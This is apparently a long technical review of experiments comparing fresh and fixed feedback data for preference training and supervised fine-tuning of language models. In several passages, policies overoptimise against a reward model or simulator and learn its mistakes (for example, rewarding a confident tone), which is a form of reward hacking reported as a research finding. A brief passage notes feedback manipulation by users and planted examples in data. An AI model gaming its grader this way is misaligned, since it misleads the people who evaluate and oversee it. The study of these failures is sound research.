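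The projection is very sensitive to this ratio, so small errors in fitting the curves have large effects on the result. If the saving at 20,000 labels is held at 10, a ratio of 1.8 would give a saving of about 230 at a million labels, and a ratio of 2.5 would give about 3,500.

The projection also extends far beyond the data. A million labels is five times as many as the experiment had, and the matching billion for offline training is 5,000 times as many. Nobody has tested the curve by training a policy on a billion comparisons.

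The formula assumes that both procedures approach a win rate of 100% if they get enough labels. That is doubtful for offline training, because all its labels concern responses from the starting policy. If this leaves its reward model permanently wrong about some responses that the trained policy writes, the win rate will level off. No number of offline labels would then match exploration, and the saving in labels would have no limit. Exploration could also level off, for example because a 9-billion-parameter policy cannot satisfy the rater any better, and then the saving would be smaller than projected. Unlike the measured tenfold saving, the thousandfold saving is an extrapolation that depends on the shape of both curves far beyond the data.

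### When the rater also marks the exam

In these experiments, the simulator that supplies the labels also calculates the final win rate. This is a reasonable way to compare how quickly the procedures learn a given set of preferences, but it can't show whether people would like the result.

If the simulator gives too much credit to a confident tone, a procedure that learns the simulator's preferences from a tenth of the labels will learn this mistake just as quickly, and its win rate will rise as a result. People may even prefer the outputs of the less efficient procedure, because the more efficient one fits the simulator more closely, including its mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues saw something similar when they optimised a policy too hard against one frozen reward model, but they could detect the problem because they had human raters.

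Evaluating with a separate judge gives some protection against the training rater's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues used their training rater for the two win rates above, but they also ran AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a different model. The score rose from 36.1 with plain online DPO to 41.6 with the exploration bonus, so the improvement also appeared under a second judge. However, two models can share a mistake, particularly if both learned from similar human data.

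Asghari and colleagues could test their result with people with modest effort. Raters would only have to compare the finished policies' responses to the 1,000 evaluation prompts, which is much less work than supplying the training labels. If people also rated the two policies as equally good, the tenfold saving would be much more likely to reflect something people value.

### Why fresh responses help without fresh labels

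Every procedure in Asghari and colleagues' experiment trains the policy on responses it has just written. In 2024, Tang and colleagues had compared this approach with training a policy directly on stored pairs.

Tang and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter T5 model, trained on human comparisons, as their simulated rater. It relabelled four datasets of stored pairs: summaries, helpful conversations, harmless conversations, and side-by-side answers from the website Chatbot Arena. They trained the offline policies directly on these labels. For the online policies, they first trained a proxy, a 770-million-parameter preference model, on the same labels, then used it to judge each new pair of responses. In the main comparison, the rater therefore gave no new labels and was used again only to score the finished policies.

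Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model because both online and offline training overoptimised on all four datasets. Online training generally did better at the same divergence. Its best policies also beat the best offline ones on every dataset, by larger margins on summaries and helpfulness. If anything, the comparison favoured offline training, since Tang and colleagues tried many settings for it and only one for online training.

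They then tested five explanations for the gap.

The online policy sees a wider range of responses, including good ones that the stored data lack. To test whether this is enough to explain the benefit of online training, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, along with the proxy's judgments, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run. When the pairs were in random order, the new policy in most cases did little better than one trained on the original dataset, though a small amount of shuffling did no harm. The policy apparently needs to see responses close to what it currently writes, and responses from other stages of training are not a substitute, even in large numbers. On the Chatbot Arena data, however, the shuffled pairs gave nearly the full benefit of online training.

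To test whether better responses would improve offline training, Tang and colleagues had the final online policy write both responses in every pair and the large rater label them. A new policy trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly on the SFT model and performed far worse than the policy that had written them. Offline training did benefit when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, where training starts. Making the two responses more different from each other did not help by itself. Comparisons between excellent responses from a stronger model may therefore teach a weak policy little.

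**Accuracy as a judge.** A policy trained with DPO or a similar loss can judge two responses by predicting that the one whose probability has risen more will win. The proxy was better at this than a policy of the same size, which partly supports the explanation. But the policies that judged more accurately did not write better responses. Offline training raised accuracy on the stored pairs to between 60% and 70%, while the online policies stayed around or below 50% and still wrote better responses.

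Offline training can therefore lower its loss without making good responses more likely. Suppose the policy gives each of two stored letters a probability of 1%, and training lowers the winner to 0.5% and the loser to 0.1%. The winner is now five times as likely as the loser, so the policy ranks the pair correctly, but it produces the winner half as often as before. The other 1.4 percentage points have gone to letters outside the dataset, whose quality nobody has checked. An online policy would have produced some of those letters during training, and the proxy would have evaluated them. Tang and colleagues found that winners became less likely in every kind of run, most sharply in the offline ones.

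If offline training does worse because the loss lowers the probability of rejected responses, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on only the preferred response in each pair should avoid the problem. Online training still did better on most of the datasets, so the loss function is not the whole cause. With SFT, however, training on the shuffled online pairs worked about as well as real online training. Coverage is therefore a good explanation of the gap for SFT, but a poor one for losses that compare two responses.

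**Model size.** Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. As the policies grew, the gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank slowly. The gap between online training and training on the shuffled pairs shrank much faster on two of the three datasets tested, so for larger models the range of responses may matter more and their order less. Even the largest of these policies is small by current standards, and the trend may continue in larger models.

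None of the five explanations accounts for the whole gap, but the tests do not rule out all of them. The coverage explanation failed for the small models trained with a pairwise loss but held up well for larger models and for supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. The most consistent finding is that training data should stay close to what the policy writes at that point in training.

The proxy also became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the stored pairs, which may partly explain why online training eventually went wrong too. Correcting the proxy would have required new labels from the large rater, as in the simulations where Wolf and colleagues follow overoptimisation through four rounds.

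### Written feedback from a model acting as the expert

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested whether written critiques gathered during training could reduce the number of responses an expert has to read. A critique can explain what is wrong with a response, while a choice between two responses conveys at most one bit of information. Because they were interested in tasks that few people can judge well, they used a strong language model as the expert and a weaker one as the policy.

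In one setting, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 assessed them. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI alignment research proposals and Claude Opus 4.5 assessed the plans. In both, the Opus model acted as the expert, writing a detailed critique and then giving a score out of 100. During training, a second copy of the policy's model acted as the grader and supplied the rewards.

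Ye and Benton trained the policy against the grader until the expert's score began to fall, or for a fixed number of steps. The expert then assessed fresh responses, and Ye and Benton used its critiques to improve the grader before continuing training. The responses and labels were therefore both fresh, although no person wrote them.

To measure success, they first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which takes on the order of 100,000 assessments. This raised the score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The table gives the share of that improvement each method recovered and how many times fewer assessments it needed.

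| Policy | How the grader learned | Improvement recovered | Reduction in expert assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Used the expert's instructions only | 8% | Expert used only to decide when to stop |
| Qwen3-8B | New written rubric each round | Up to 35% | About 50 times |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning on small batches of critiques | About 80% | Up to 20 times |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning on large batches of critiques | 100% | 3 times |
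| Haiku 4.5 | Used the expert's instructions only | 39% | Expert used only to decide when to stop |
| Haiku 4.5 | New written rubric each round | About 35% | About 30 times |
| Haiku 4.5 | Fine-tuning on critiques | 100% | 10 times |

A strong model wrote the rubrics, which were marking instructions meant to bring the grader's assessments closer to the expert's, after reading ten responses with both sets of assessments. Ye and Benton rewrote the rubrics over three or four rounds, but almost all the benefit came from the first version. With Haiku, the rubrics did no better than the expert's original instructions. The difference between 35% and 39% is less than one point on the expert's scale, so the two were effectively equal.

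Ye and Benton suggest that a more capable grader may benefit less from extra guidance. Another possible factor is that Haiku and its expert are both Claude models and may have had similar standards from the start. Either way, fresh feedback is of little use if the grader can't learn from it. In these runs, most of the expert's assessments were used to choose between rubrics and detect overoptimisation.

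Choosing informative examples did not help the rubrics either. Ye and Benton tried responses on which the grader's marks varied most and responses on which the grader and expert disagreed most, and neither worked better than a random choice. This does not necessarily contradict Asghari and colleagues, because a rubric based on ten examples leaves little room for careful selection to help. Two rubrics written from the same ten examples differed more than the selection methods did.

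Fine-tuning the grader worked much better, and the written critiques were important for this. When the Qwen grader was trained only on the expert's scores, it began to reward the wrong things within 200 training steps in every round, even though it had as much data as in the most successful runs. Training it on the critiques alone worked as well as training it on both.

The last column of the table compares each method with having the expert score every training response. This does not measure the benefit of rounds, because a developer who fine-tuned a grader once, before training, would also avoid most of that scoring. The main experiments do not include such a grader trained on the same total number of assessments.

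The closest test to this control is a smaller one with Qwen, in which Ye and Benton used the grader from each round of fine-tuning to train a new policy from the start. Training with the first grader, which was trained only on the starting policy's stories, did not recover the whole improvement. Training with the second-round and third-round graders did, but those graders had also been trained on more assessments.

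All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on stories from near the start of training, but the later graders agreed with the expert more on stories from several hundred steps in. The freshness of the stories probably mattered, because more assessments of the old kind of story should have improved agreement on the early stories too. To confirm this, Ye and Benton would need to give the first grader extra stories from the starting policy until it had as many assessments as the third.

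## Experiments on supervised fine-tuning

SFT trains a model to reproduce a target, so a rater's preference between two responses isn't enough. Each round requires correcting the current model's responses, writing new examples that expose its mistakes, or selecting the responses worth copying. People did at least part of this work in experiments from 2021 and 2023, but a stronger model or an automatic check did it in more recent ones.

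### Examples written against the current model

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers write training examples over 20 rounds for natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a paragraph and decides whether a given sentence follows from it. Workers wrote sentences about ten paragraphs from old books and gave each sentence its correct label.

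Wallace and colleagues had workers write sentences under three conditions, with different workers in each. In the first, workers wrote without seeing any model. In the second, they saw how a frozen model classified each sentence, and earned a bonus if the model was wrong and other workers confirmed the label. In the third, workers had the same incentive, but the researchers retrained the model after every round on all the sentences written against it so far. Each condition produced 11,000 sentences, of which about 7,000 passed the label check.

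Wallace and colleagues then trained the same starting model on each set and tested it on about 1,000 examples that researchers had written without trying to fool a model. The ordinary examples worked best for the first four rounds, but their benefit then levelled off. After 20 rounds, the examples written against the retrained model led to 26% fewer errors than the ordinary ones. The best model trained on examples written against the retrained model was right 84.4% of the time, which implies about 79% for training on ordinary examples. People scored 93.2%.

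The comparison between the frozen and retrained models is the most informative about freshness, because workers tried to fool a model in both cases. The examples written against the retrained model gave significantly better results, even though there were 3% fewer of them. A frozen model keeps making the same mistakes, so workers can earn the bonus repeatedly with the same tricks. The retrained model became harder to fool, and workers responded with increasingly complex sentences.

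The advantage was smaller when Wallace and colleagues trained a newer model on the same data. The examples written against the retrained model led to 16% fewer errors than the ordinary ones. On two standard tests with other paragraphs, none of the three sets made much difference. Examples written against a model cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues still considered them better value than a larger number of ordinary ones.

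The questions in this experiment were fresh, but there were no fresh responses to correct because a classifier outputs only a label. The equivalent for a model that writes letters would be to have people invent requests that the current model handles badly and write good replies to them.

### Rewriting drafts with human advice

People can also comment on what a model has written. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tried this with summaries of Reddit posts:

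1. A model writes a summary.
2. A person describes its most important shortcoming.
3. A model uses this advice to write five new versions, and then picks the one that follows the advice best.
4. The developer runs SFT on the chosen version.

A person judges the draft, and a model then writes the rewrite used as the training target. In the main experiment, an instruction-tuned relative of GPT-3 wrote both the drafts and the rewrites. OpenAI's service did not allow customers to fine-tune that model, so Scheurer and colleagues trained the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 instead. Strictly speaking, even the first drafts were therefore off-policy, since they did not come from the model being trained.

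When the model was trained on 5,000 examples, raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model trained on 5,000 human-written summaries. When raters ranked the same summaries again alongside a different set of competing summaries, the figures were 36.0% and 35.4%. Each figure has a standard error of nearly two points, so the two kinds of training were about equally good.

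That is still surprising, because raters preferred the human-written targets to the original drafts 83% of the time, compared with 69% for the rewrites. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the rewrites were easier to learn, since GPT-3 already assigned them higher probability, with an average loss of 1.37 compared with 1.61 for the human summaries. A model may therefore learn as much from a somewhat worse target if it is closer to what the model would write anyway.

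However, writing the advice took people almost as long as writing a summary from scratch, an average of 183 seconds compared with 196. Choosing between two summaries took 62 seconds.

### Two and three rounds of advice

The main experiment had only one round. In a smaller experiment, Scheurer and colleagues collected new human advice on 100 summaries at a time from the latest trained model. They compared the resulting models with models trained on the same number of first-round rewrites.

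| Model trained in rounds | Model trained on first-round rewrites only | Raters preferred rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, continuing from the last model | 200 rewrites, in two stages of 100 | 53.2% |
| Two rounds, continuing from the last model | 200 rewrites at once | 49.4% |
| Three rounds, continuing from the last model | 300 rewrites at once | 50.9% |
| Two rounds pooled, training from scratch | 200 rewrites at once | 48.9% |
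| Three rounds pooled, training from scratch | 300 rewrites at once | 55.6% |

Each percentage has a standard error of 1.9 points, so only the last is clearly above 50%. One clear result in five comparisons is weak evidence, but it fits DAgger's method of retraining on the whole pool. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that the models trained one round after another forgot part of what they had learned in earlier rounds. They could not explain why pooling helped with three rounds but not with two.

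This test was small, but it combined three features that rarely appear together: people gave fresh feedback on the current model's text, both methods used the same amount of data, and people judged the results.

### A teacher who takes over partway

Compounding errors are a particular concern for agents, models that work in steps, such as running a search, reading the results and searching again. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, Ye, Blanchet, Bayati and colleagues (2026) ask whether a teacher's effort is better used for more full demonstrations or for taking over from a student partway through a task.

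The teacher was a stronger language model, not a person. The procedure had a single round:

1. Train a student on full demonstrations from the teacher.
2. Let the student attempt the training tasks, and pick a random step in each attempt.
3. Have the teacher take over at that step, either for a few steps or until the task ends.
4. Add the teacher's steps to the demonstrations, and train a new student from the original base model.

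The student's steps stay in the training text as context, but only the teacher's steps count toward the loss. The new student therefore learns how to continue after a mistake without learning to make it.

Ye and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA, where the model answers questions by searching Wikipedia; on 70 command-line tasks; and on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The table gives differences in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The savings are relative to the best model trained only on full demonstrations.

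| Benchmark | Teacher takes over for | Gain over the first student | Gain over the best demonstration-only model | Saving in teacher cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2 steps | +1.55 (1.19 to 1.91) | +0.50 (0.14 to 0.86) | 20.4% |
| Terminal tasks | 3 steps | +7.65 (1.77 to 13.65) | +5.43 (0.43 to 10.41) | 82.7% |
| ALFWorld | The rest of the task | +3.96 (1.45 to 6.53) | +1.12 (−1.49 to 3.82) | 4.9% |

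The ALFWorld interval in the fourth column includes zero, so taking over may have been no better there than adding demonstrations. On the terminal tasks, 5.43 points is about four tasks out of 70. The intervals account for the choice of test tasks but not for random variation in training. Ye and colleagues used test scores to choose which take-over lengths and which demonstration-only models to compare, which could favour either method.

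The large saving on terminal tasks comes from using far fewer demonstrations. The demonstration-only models trained on up to 15,209 demonstrations, each for a different task, while the first student trained on 1,520. Its successor trained on 760 of those 1,520 plus 760 three-step continuations. Replacing half of the demonstrations in this way raised accuracy by 7.65 points without increasing the number of examples.

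The number of steps the teacher took mattered a great deal. With a single step, the new student did no better than the first one on the terminal tasks or ALFWorld (differences of −0.1 and −0.6 points). DAgger also collects expert actions one at a time, but at every point the learner reaches, while this teacher took over at only one point in each attempt. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* suggests that one step may be too short to show how to recover from an error. A single step also provides much less text to learn from.

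On HotpotQA, stopping the teacher after two steps worked about as well as letting it finish. On ALFWorld, where tasks can take up to 50 steps, stopping after five steps reduced the teacher's output by 22% and lowered the score by 1.77 points, though the interval for that drop includes zero. Stopping after three steps lowered the score by 3.82 points, with an interval that excludes zero.

Extra steps are also cheap because companies charge less for text a model has already read, typically about a tenth of the usual price. The teacher has to read the student's whole history before its first step, but it can reuse most of that reading for later steps. Suppose the history is 10,000 tokens long, and 1,000 tokens cost one unit to read, 0.1 to reread and five to write. If the teacher writes 500 tokens per step and the environment returns another 500, the first step costs 12.5 units and the second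 costs 4.5.

Discarding continuations in which the teacher failed had no clear effect on accuracy, and it did not reduce the cost of the teacher because the teacher had already generated them. Calling the teacher only when the student had failed cut that cost by 30% on HotpotQA and 42% on ALFWorld. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell by 0.48 points, but dropping everything past the teacher's third step recovered most of this loss. Very long continuations may come from a teacher that is also struggling with the task.

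Ye and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation, in which the student writes every step and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. On ALFWorld households not in the training data, this reached 72.9% at best, after 9.9 hours of processor time. Three-step continuations reached 77.2% in 0.67 hours. Distillation scored lower even though its data is entirely on-policy, but its objective is also different, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the objective.

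### Training on the model's own correct answers

SFT needs no teacher when a program can check answers. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* to shorten the reasoning that models write before answering mathematics questions. At each training step, the current model writes several solutions to each question. A program keeps those that are correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens, and the model trains on them with the ordinary SFT loss.

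For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average solution on five mathematics benchmarks shrank from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average solution shrank from 8,199 tokens to 2,454, and accuracy fell from 73.3% to 72.8%.

To test whether fresh solutions were responsible, Zhao and colleagues built a variant that samples less often. In each of seven rounds, it gathers enough solutions for 50 training steps and then trains on them for one pass. The filter and number of questions are unchanged. On a mathematics benchmark with the larger model, this variant shortened solutions only modestly and lost substantial accuracy.

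The variant that Zhao and colleagues describe as training on a fixed dataset actually trains in seven rounds. The experiment therefore compares very frequent rounds with less frequent ones, and a delay of at most 50 steps was apparently enough to do harm.

In theory, the delay should not matter much. A pass/fail filter leaves the passing solutions in the same proportions relative to each other, so a model that learned the filtered set perfectly would gain nothing from a second round. In practice, training moves the model only part of the way toward that set. The solutions probably shortened less because the stored ones came from a model that wrote longer solutions, and training on them pulls the current model back toward that length. The loss of accuracy is harder to explain, because every stored solution was correct.

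In Tang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, SFT on the shuffled data from an online run worked about as well as online training. However, their shuffled data included responses from late in the run, so it covered the kind of text that the policy was moving towards, whereas each batch in the mathematics variant came from a policy that training was moving away from.

Training in frequent rounds also failed sometimes. When Zhao and colleagues sampled at a lower temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable words more often, solutions became too short and accuracy fell. In another run, they divided each solution's loss by its length, which gives the words in short solutions more weight. After about 250 steps, both length and accuracy had dropped almost to zero. In both cases, the program still checked every new solution correctly.

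### Fluent Norwegian from a poor judge

A fixed dataset may be worse because of its contents rather than its age. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, using Norwegian, which has few human-written demonstrations for fine-tuning. The usual remedy is to machine-translate English demonstrations, which tends to produce slightly unnatural text.

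Samuel and colleagues trained two models from the same Norwegian base model on the same translated prompts. They trained the first with SFT on the translated answers. They gave the second a short SFT stage on 1,000 English conversations, then trained it with reinforcement learning on its own Norwegian responses. Another language model, with access to the dataset's original English answers, scored these responses for overall quality. They did not instruct the scoring model to reward fluency, and its own Norwegian was poor.

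Five native speakers then compared the models' responses to 100 prompts. The model trained on its own responses won 67.5% of the comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. About a third were ties, which implies roughly 51 wins and 16 losses. With 100 prompts, the figure could be off by about nine points either way, not enough to reverse the result.

The native speakers supplied no feedback for training. The fresh labels came from the judge model, whose own fluency had very little effect on the fluency of the trained model. Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with eight different judges and measured fluency with an automatic scorer, which agreed with the native speakers' verdicts 86% of the time, excluding ties. The judges scored between 39% and 84%, while the models trained with them all scored between 92% and 94%. The model trained by SFT on translations scored 86%.

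This is because a judge only chooses among the model's own sentences, and the model had learned fluent Norwegian in pretraining. Translated targets put unnatural sentences directly into the training data. Using a translated version of only the 1,000 conversations in the initial SFT stage lowered the final fluency score from 94.2% to 91.0%.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether fixed data becomes outdated, because it changed the objective from SFT to reinforcement learning and compared the model's own text with flawed targets. A developer who could afford demonstrations written by native speakers might get equally fluent text from a fixed dataset, so the result matters most when good demonstrations are unavailable.

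### What the model forgets

The loss of fluency is an example of catastrophic forgetting, where fine-tuning on a new task can damage skills the model already had. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured this in *RL's Razor* by training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then testing it on six unrelated benchmarks.

One study compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and favours those that score above the group's average. The scores came from a correctness check, and there was no KL penalty. Because forgetting depends on settings such as the learning rate, the study trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping earlier skills. GRPO improved on the new task with almost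 no loss elsewhere, while SFT reached similar scores only by losing earlier skills.

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own answers and learns from incorrect ones. Other researchers had attributed GRPO's benefits to the incorrect answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested all four combinations of the two factors on the science questions to separate their effects.

| | Answers from the current model | Stored answers from elsewhere |
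|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | SFT on its own correct answers: little forgetting | Ordinary SFT: much forgetting |
| Correct and incorrect answers | GRPO: little forgetting | SimPO, a relative of DPO: much forgetting |

The top row matters for SFT because both cells use the same loss, so the difference between them comes from the source of the answers. A model that trained on its own correct answers kept its earlier skills about as well as one trained with GRPO.

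Shenfeld and colleagues explain this through KL divergence. Suppose a model writes a polite letter 60% of the time, a firm one 30% and a threatening one 10%, and the new task is to stop making threats. If the model trains on its own acceptable letters, it then writes polite letters 67% of the time and firm ones 33%. This is the solution closest to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.11. If a contractor's demonstrations are all firm, SFT on them also solves the task, but with a divergence of 1.20. The model now writes only firm letters and has forgotten how to write polite ones, even though the task allowed them.

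Across their language models, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting. They measured it from the original policy to the trained one, the opposite direction from the usual KL penalty. In a small image-classification experiment, where they could train to completion, the figure was 96%. They don't know why a larger divergence causes more forgetting, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

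Training on a fixed dataset can also limit forgetting if the targets are close enough to the original model's outputs. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of correct labels that required the least change from the original model. A model trained by SFT on those labels forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. They also used SFT to train a model on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned one, and it matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. Training in rounds is a convenient way to find such targets, which can then be saved as a fixed dataset for training other models.

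*Retaining by Doing* (2025), by Chen, Razin and colleagues, is about the role of on-policy data in reducing forgetting. Zhao and colleagues cite it, along with later work by Shenfeld's group, as evidence that reinforcement learning succeeds because of on-policy data rather than elaborate algorithms.

### When the model's own answers do not help

An experiment in seven European languages in *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) complicates this. It took two already fine-tuned models and trained them further on 20,000 prompts. In one version, the targets were existing answers, machine-translated except in English. In the other, the model wrote 64 responses to each prompt before training, and a reward model picked the best one as the target. Both versions used the same SFT settings. The table shows the average change across the seven languages on tests of skills such as reading comprehension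 and general knowledge.

| Targets for SFT | 9-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Existing answers, one language at a time | −3.1 | −4.9 |
| Own best responses, one language at a time | −0.8 | −6.1 |
| Existing answers, all languages together | −6.3 | −7.5 |
| Own best responses, all languages together | 0.0 | −7.4 |

Training on the model's own responses prevented most of the loss in the larger model but didn't help the smaller one at all. Zhang and colleagues point to the smaller model's limited capacity, but they also sampled the larger model at a temperature of 0.7 and the smaller one at 0.1, which produces almost only the most probable text. Such responses cover only a narrow part of what the model normally writes, so they are hardly on-policy. Lower temperatures also hurt accuracy in the mathematics experiments.

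Zhang and colleagues preserved both models' skills with DPO, using pairs of each model's own responses. The average changes were between 0.0 and +0.7 points. But the learning rate was 40 times lower than for SFT, which alone could prevent a lot of forgetting.

Training on targets that a model can easily predict does not necessarily change it less. In Scheurer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3 assigned the rewrites a higher probability than the human summaries. Yet SFT on the rewrites moved the model twice as far from its starting point as SFT on the human summaries did, with a KL divergence of 1.10 compared with 0.55. They measured this on text generated without a prompt, so the divergence on the summarisation task may have been different.

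### Which comparisons isolate freshness

Most of these experiments varied other factors besides the age of the data. In the table, "fresh" means any data the developer collected in response to a trained model.

| Comparison | Who or what gave feedback | What was fresh | Equal amount of data? | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues: retrained or frozen model | People | Questions and labels | Nearly | Nothing by design |
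| Scheurer and colleagues: pooled rounds or first-round rewrites | People, with a model writing the targets | Drafts and advice | Yes | Nothing by design |
| *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*: continuations or demonstrations | A stronger model | Starting points and teacher's steps | No | Length of the teacher's text; sometimes the number of tasks |
| Zhao and colleagues: new solutions every step or every 50 steps | A program | Solutions and checks | Same number of questions | Nothing by design |
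| Samuel and colleagues: own responses or translations | A model | Responses and scores | Same number of training samples | Objective and quality of the targets |
| Shenfeld and colleagues: own correct answers or stored ones | A program | Answers and checks | Same prompts | Author of the answers |

The three comparisons designed to vary only whether the data was fresh all give some support to fresh data. However, one concerns a classifier, one has at most 300 examples, and one relies on answers that a program can check. The test with 300 examples is the closest evidence for a developer deciding whether to pay people to correct a chat model's drafts. In that test, rounds helped only when the model was retrained from scratch on the examples from all rounds.

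## Experiments on how much fresh data is needed

Fresh feedback is slow and expensive to collect, so developers want to know how little is enough. The best-known argument for a small fixed dataset dates from 2023. Later experiments refreshed the responses less often, mixed old responses with new ones, or changed the training objective so that old responses worked as well as new ones.

### A thousand good examples

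Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations, using SFT and no preference comparisons. They took 750 from the websites Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They kept only well-rated Stack Exchange answers that were 1,200 to 4,096 characters long and not written in the first person.

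They expected so few examples to be enough because they hypothesized that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

Crowdworkers compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They rated LIMA's response as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a LLaMA model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-generated examples.

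These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so crowdworkers strictly preferred GPT-4 57% of the time. DaVinci003 started from a different pretrained model, so its worse results are weak evidence about the value of human feedback. A cleaner test would have been to give LIMA a round of preference training and check whether it improved.

In smaller experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering the examples for quality raised the average response rating by half a point on a six-point scale, but using up to 16 times as many examples from the same filtered source made no difference. A model that has stopped improving with one kind of data can still learn from another. In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, ordinary examples also stopped helping after a few rounds, while examples written to fool the current model kept reducing errors.

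LIMA benefited from something close to a second round. Zhou and colleagues held ten conversations with the trained model, and in six it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. They then added 30 dialogues to the dataset and trained again from the pretrained model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to one in 46. It took conversations with the trained model to show how much the added dialogues were needed, although they did not correct the failed replies and could have been in the dataset from the start.

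Later work has mostly supported the claim that quality matters more than quantity. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes a recurring finding that small, carefully chosen datasets rival large, weakly filtered ones. In *LIMI* (2025), a model trained on 78 curated examples scored 73.5% on a benchmark for agents, while a model trained on 10,000 examples from another dataset scored 47.8%. These comparisons use fixed datasets, so they provide little evidence about whether fresh data would have worked even better.

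Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis found that many tasks need a great deal of fine-tuning before performance levels off, as Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) recount in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) concludes that reasoning may be less superficial than earlier findings suggested.

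Vergara-Browne and colleagues try to settle the argument by defining the hypothesis more exactly. They consider the length of the shortest program that can reach a given score on a task, given access to the pretrained model. The program can contain training examples, changes to the model's parameters or a prompt. On some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance, which supports the hypothesis. However, this measure leaves out the work of finding the program. Even if a model needs only a thousand examples, a developer may have to study several versions of the model to find the right ones.

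### What a fixed dataset is good for

A fixed dataset has practical advantages even where fresh data would train a better model. For example, one person can read all 1,000 of LIMA's examples (about 750,000 tokens) in roughly 40 hours and remove bad ones before any model learns from them. In Ziegler and colleagues' online runs, by contrast, the reward model could learn from a careless rater before anyone noticed the problem.

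Other researchers can also reuse a fixed dataset. UltraFeedback, for example, is a public collection of about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various language models. Two of the experiments below build on it, each with labels from a different preference model, and neither required paying people for new prompts or judgments.

A fixed dataset also makes it easier to compare training methods. If two methods train on the same stored comparisons, any difference in the results comes from the methods or from chance. With training in rounds, each method's policy generates its own responses, so a better method also ends up with different data.

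Users can manipulate feedback collected from the product, but not a dataset that the developer closed before releasing the model. The earlier work on malicious curation suggests that adding some real data may not undo the damage. A fixed dataset gathered from public websites may also contain planted examples, but the developer only has to look for them once.

The drawback of a fixed dataset is that it cannot be updated to cover attacks its writers did not foresee. LIMA's dataset included 13 harmful or offensive requests, and the written answers declined most or all of them. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It did worse when the intent was implicit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the model is less robust than a commercial product.

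### How often to refresh the responses

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several schedules ranging from a fixed dataset to fully online training, using DPO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A separate copy of the model wrote the responses, and the researchers replaced it with the current policy after every $s$ updates to the policy. Training is fully online when $s = 1$. In the offline runs, the starting model wrote all the responses.

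The experiments covered two tasks. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each training pair combined a correct solution with an incorrect one. For ordinary user requests, a frozen reward model scored the responses, and each pair combined the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. The first two columns of the table give accuracy on mathematics tests, and the last two give scores on chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o.

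| Responses come from | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| The starting model only | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| A copy refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | not reported | not reported |
| A copy refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| A copy refreshed every 5 updates | not reported | not reported | 58.5 | 49.8 |
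| The current policy | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |

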